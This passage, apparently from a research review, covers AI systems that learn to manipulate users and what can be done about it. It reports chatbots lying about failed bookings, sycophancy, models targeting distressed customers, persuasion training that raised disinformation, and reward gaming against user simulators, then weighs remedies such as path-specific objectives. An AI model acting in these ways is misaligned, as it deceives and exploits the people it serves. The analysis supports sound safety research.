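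Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. A penalty that omits a variable could redirect influence in the same way.

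No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. But later work suggests that systems can game real people's approval in similar ways. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, and that sycophancy increased users' trust in the models. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' wellbeing, points out that OpenAI has had to roll back overly flattering updates.

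Models may not need special training to find vulnerable people either. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), researchers gave 15 models a business goal to pursue in conversations with customers, and 12 targeted customers who disclosed distress or financial strain. Two GPT models showed no significant targeting, so the behaviour is avoidable. Detectors trained to recognise exploitative replies were less accurate when the customer's kind of vulnerability was missing from the training data.

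### Quirks of the simulator and weaknesses of people

Training against simulated users can also produce behaviour that works only on the simulator. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained one assistant against a language model prompted to play a user. Its score with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared assistants while working on writing tasks, its replies beat those of the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. An assistant trained against a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1% of the time. Using a larger model to play the user did not significantly help unless it had learned from real messages.

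Other studies found the same pattern but tested agents only with simulated users. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained against a simulator with little variety earned steadily more reward from it, but its performance with a different simulator rose and then fell. Agents trained against a more varied simulator held up better. *MIMESIS* (2026) built a simulator partly from human conversations. Agents trained with it did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents trained with GPT-5.5. These studies measured how well assistants did their tasks, not how much they changed users' preferences or beliefs. But a system trained to persuade could exploit a simulator in the same way, for instance by repeating its claim, a tactic that worked on the prompted simulators Moore and colleagues tested.

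A simulator can also fail to reproduce a danger that exists with real users. In the conversations that Kirk and colleagues studied, real users' sycophancy and chatbots' sycophancy reinforced each other. With simulated users, however, the chatbot became less sycophantic after the user became more sycophantic.

However, what a system learns from simulated people sometimes works on real people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, one trained model's pitches beat the original model's in 55.9% of simulated comparisons, and real people preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60% after training. On social media, the share of the other model's posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66%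 to 4.79%. Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm.

A good model of belief change can also be used to train a system to persuade. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trained a persuader by rewarding it according to a simulated person's beliefs during the conversation. The persuader did well against simulated people not used in training. A designer who wanted to discourage influence would subtract such an estimate from the reward instead of adding it.

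### Pessimism, limits and human checks

One remedy, mentioned in the last section, is to base the penalty on the largest shift that any of several models predicts. If a second model puts C's shift at 4 in the opening example, C's score falls to 4 and it loses to A and B. However, good policies also lose if they are unfamiliar. Suppose policy D has an engagement of 7 and a true shift of 1, which makes it the best of the four, but the models' estimates of its shift range from 1 to 4. Using the largest estimate gives D a score of 3, so training rejects it. The method also needs at least one model that is roughly right about the people affected, because training will favour policies that exploit any error the models share.

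Another remedy is to keep the new policy close to those in the logs, where the model has evidence. The platform can measure this distance without a model of the person, because it knows what each policy would show. Suppose the earlier recommender, which fills 5% of its slates with political outrage, is replaced by one that may at most double that share. A run of ten such slates then occurs about once in 10 billion sessions, so training can gain little by exploiting the model's errors about long runs. But if the platform refits the model and doubles the limit each time, the share reaches 80% after four updates, and about one session in nine consists of ten outrage slates in a row. A fixed limit avoids this but prevents most improvement. The designer must also know that the old policies were acceptable and that small changes to a feed cause only small changes in people. The second condition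 fails near a tipping point.

A third approach is to measure real people's responses during training and use them to correct the model. Suh and colleagues note that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant changes, and suggest retraining it repeatedly. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) proposes training the simulator to behave more like real users. Correcting a penalty this way would require measuring people's preferences or beliefs, not only what they type.

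Such checks need more participants when a policy affects few users. Suppose a policy moves only 2% of users, each by 50 points, so that the average shift is 1 point. If each person's first rating predicts their later one with a typical error of 7 points, a randomised trial needs about 1,150 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the average shift. Looking for large individual changes takes far fewer people, since a group of 150 would contain about three who had moved 50 points. The designer still needs to know which questions to ask and how long to wait before asking them. The designer should also keep some answers out of training, because a system rewarded for people's answers can gain by influencing those answers.

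### Removing the incentive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* takes a different approach. Instead of subtracting a penalty for changing people, it calculates the reward as if they had not been changed. The designer first marks part of the person's internal state as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The system then maximises

E[ Σ r( s^π(t), z^0(t) ) ]

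where z^0(t) is the delicate part under the baseline and s^π(t) is everything else under the policy, calculated with the delicate part held to its baseline course.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the strongly left-wing user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article. If the baseline is the user's initial preferences, a path-specific objective counts every later left-wing article as worth 0.4 clicks, however polarised the user has become. Showing right-wing articles first would still lose clicks, without gaining any later.

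The system can still respond to changes it has no reason to cause. In one of the paper's examples, a person blocks the short path to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective goes the long way round, but takes the short path if the person has ended up in the river by accident.

This objective doesn't depend on an estimate of how far the policy moves people, so training can't exploit errors in one. It does need a forecast of the baseline, and a wrong forecast makes the recommendations worse, but it doesn't restore the incentive to change people as long as the forecast doesn't depend on the system's actions. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that simply freezing people's initial preferences would mean that someone who becomes interested in politics on their own keeps getting few political articles. Experiments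 alone also can't identify effects that unfold over more than one step, so the designer needs further assumptions or a simulation. The designer must also know which parts of the person to mark as delicate. If the list includes tastes but not beliefs, the incentive to change beliefs remains.

Removing a system's incentive to influence users does not stop it from influencing them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions of their objective in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues. All three slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The drift continued because users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations caused some. If the content that most interests a person also radicalises them, a system with no incentive to radicalise anyone will still show it to them.

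The approach is therefore safe only if people's preferences are "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand competing pressures, but they acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. A designer could add a penalty to limit the side effects, but training could then exploit the errors in that penalty.
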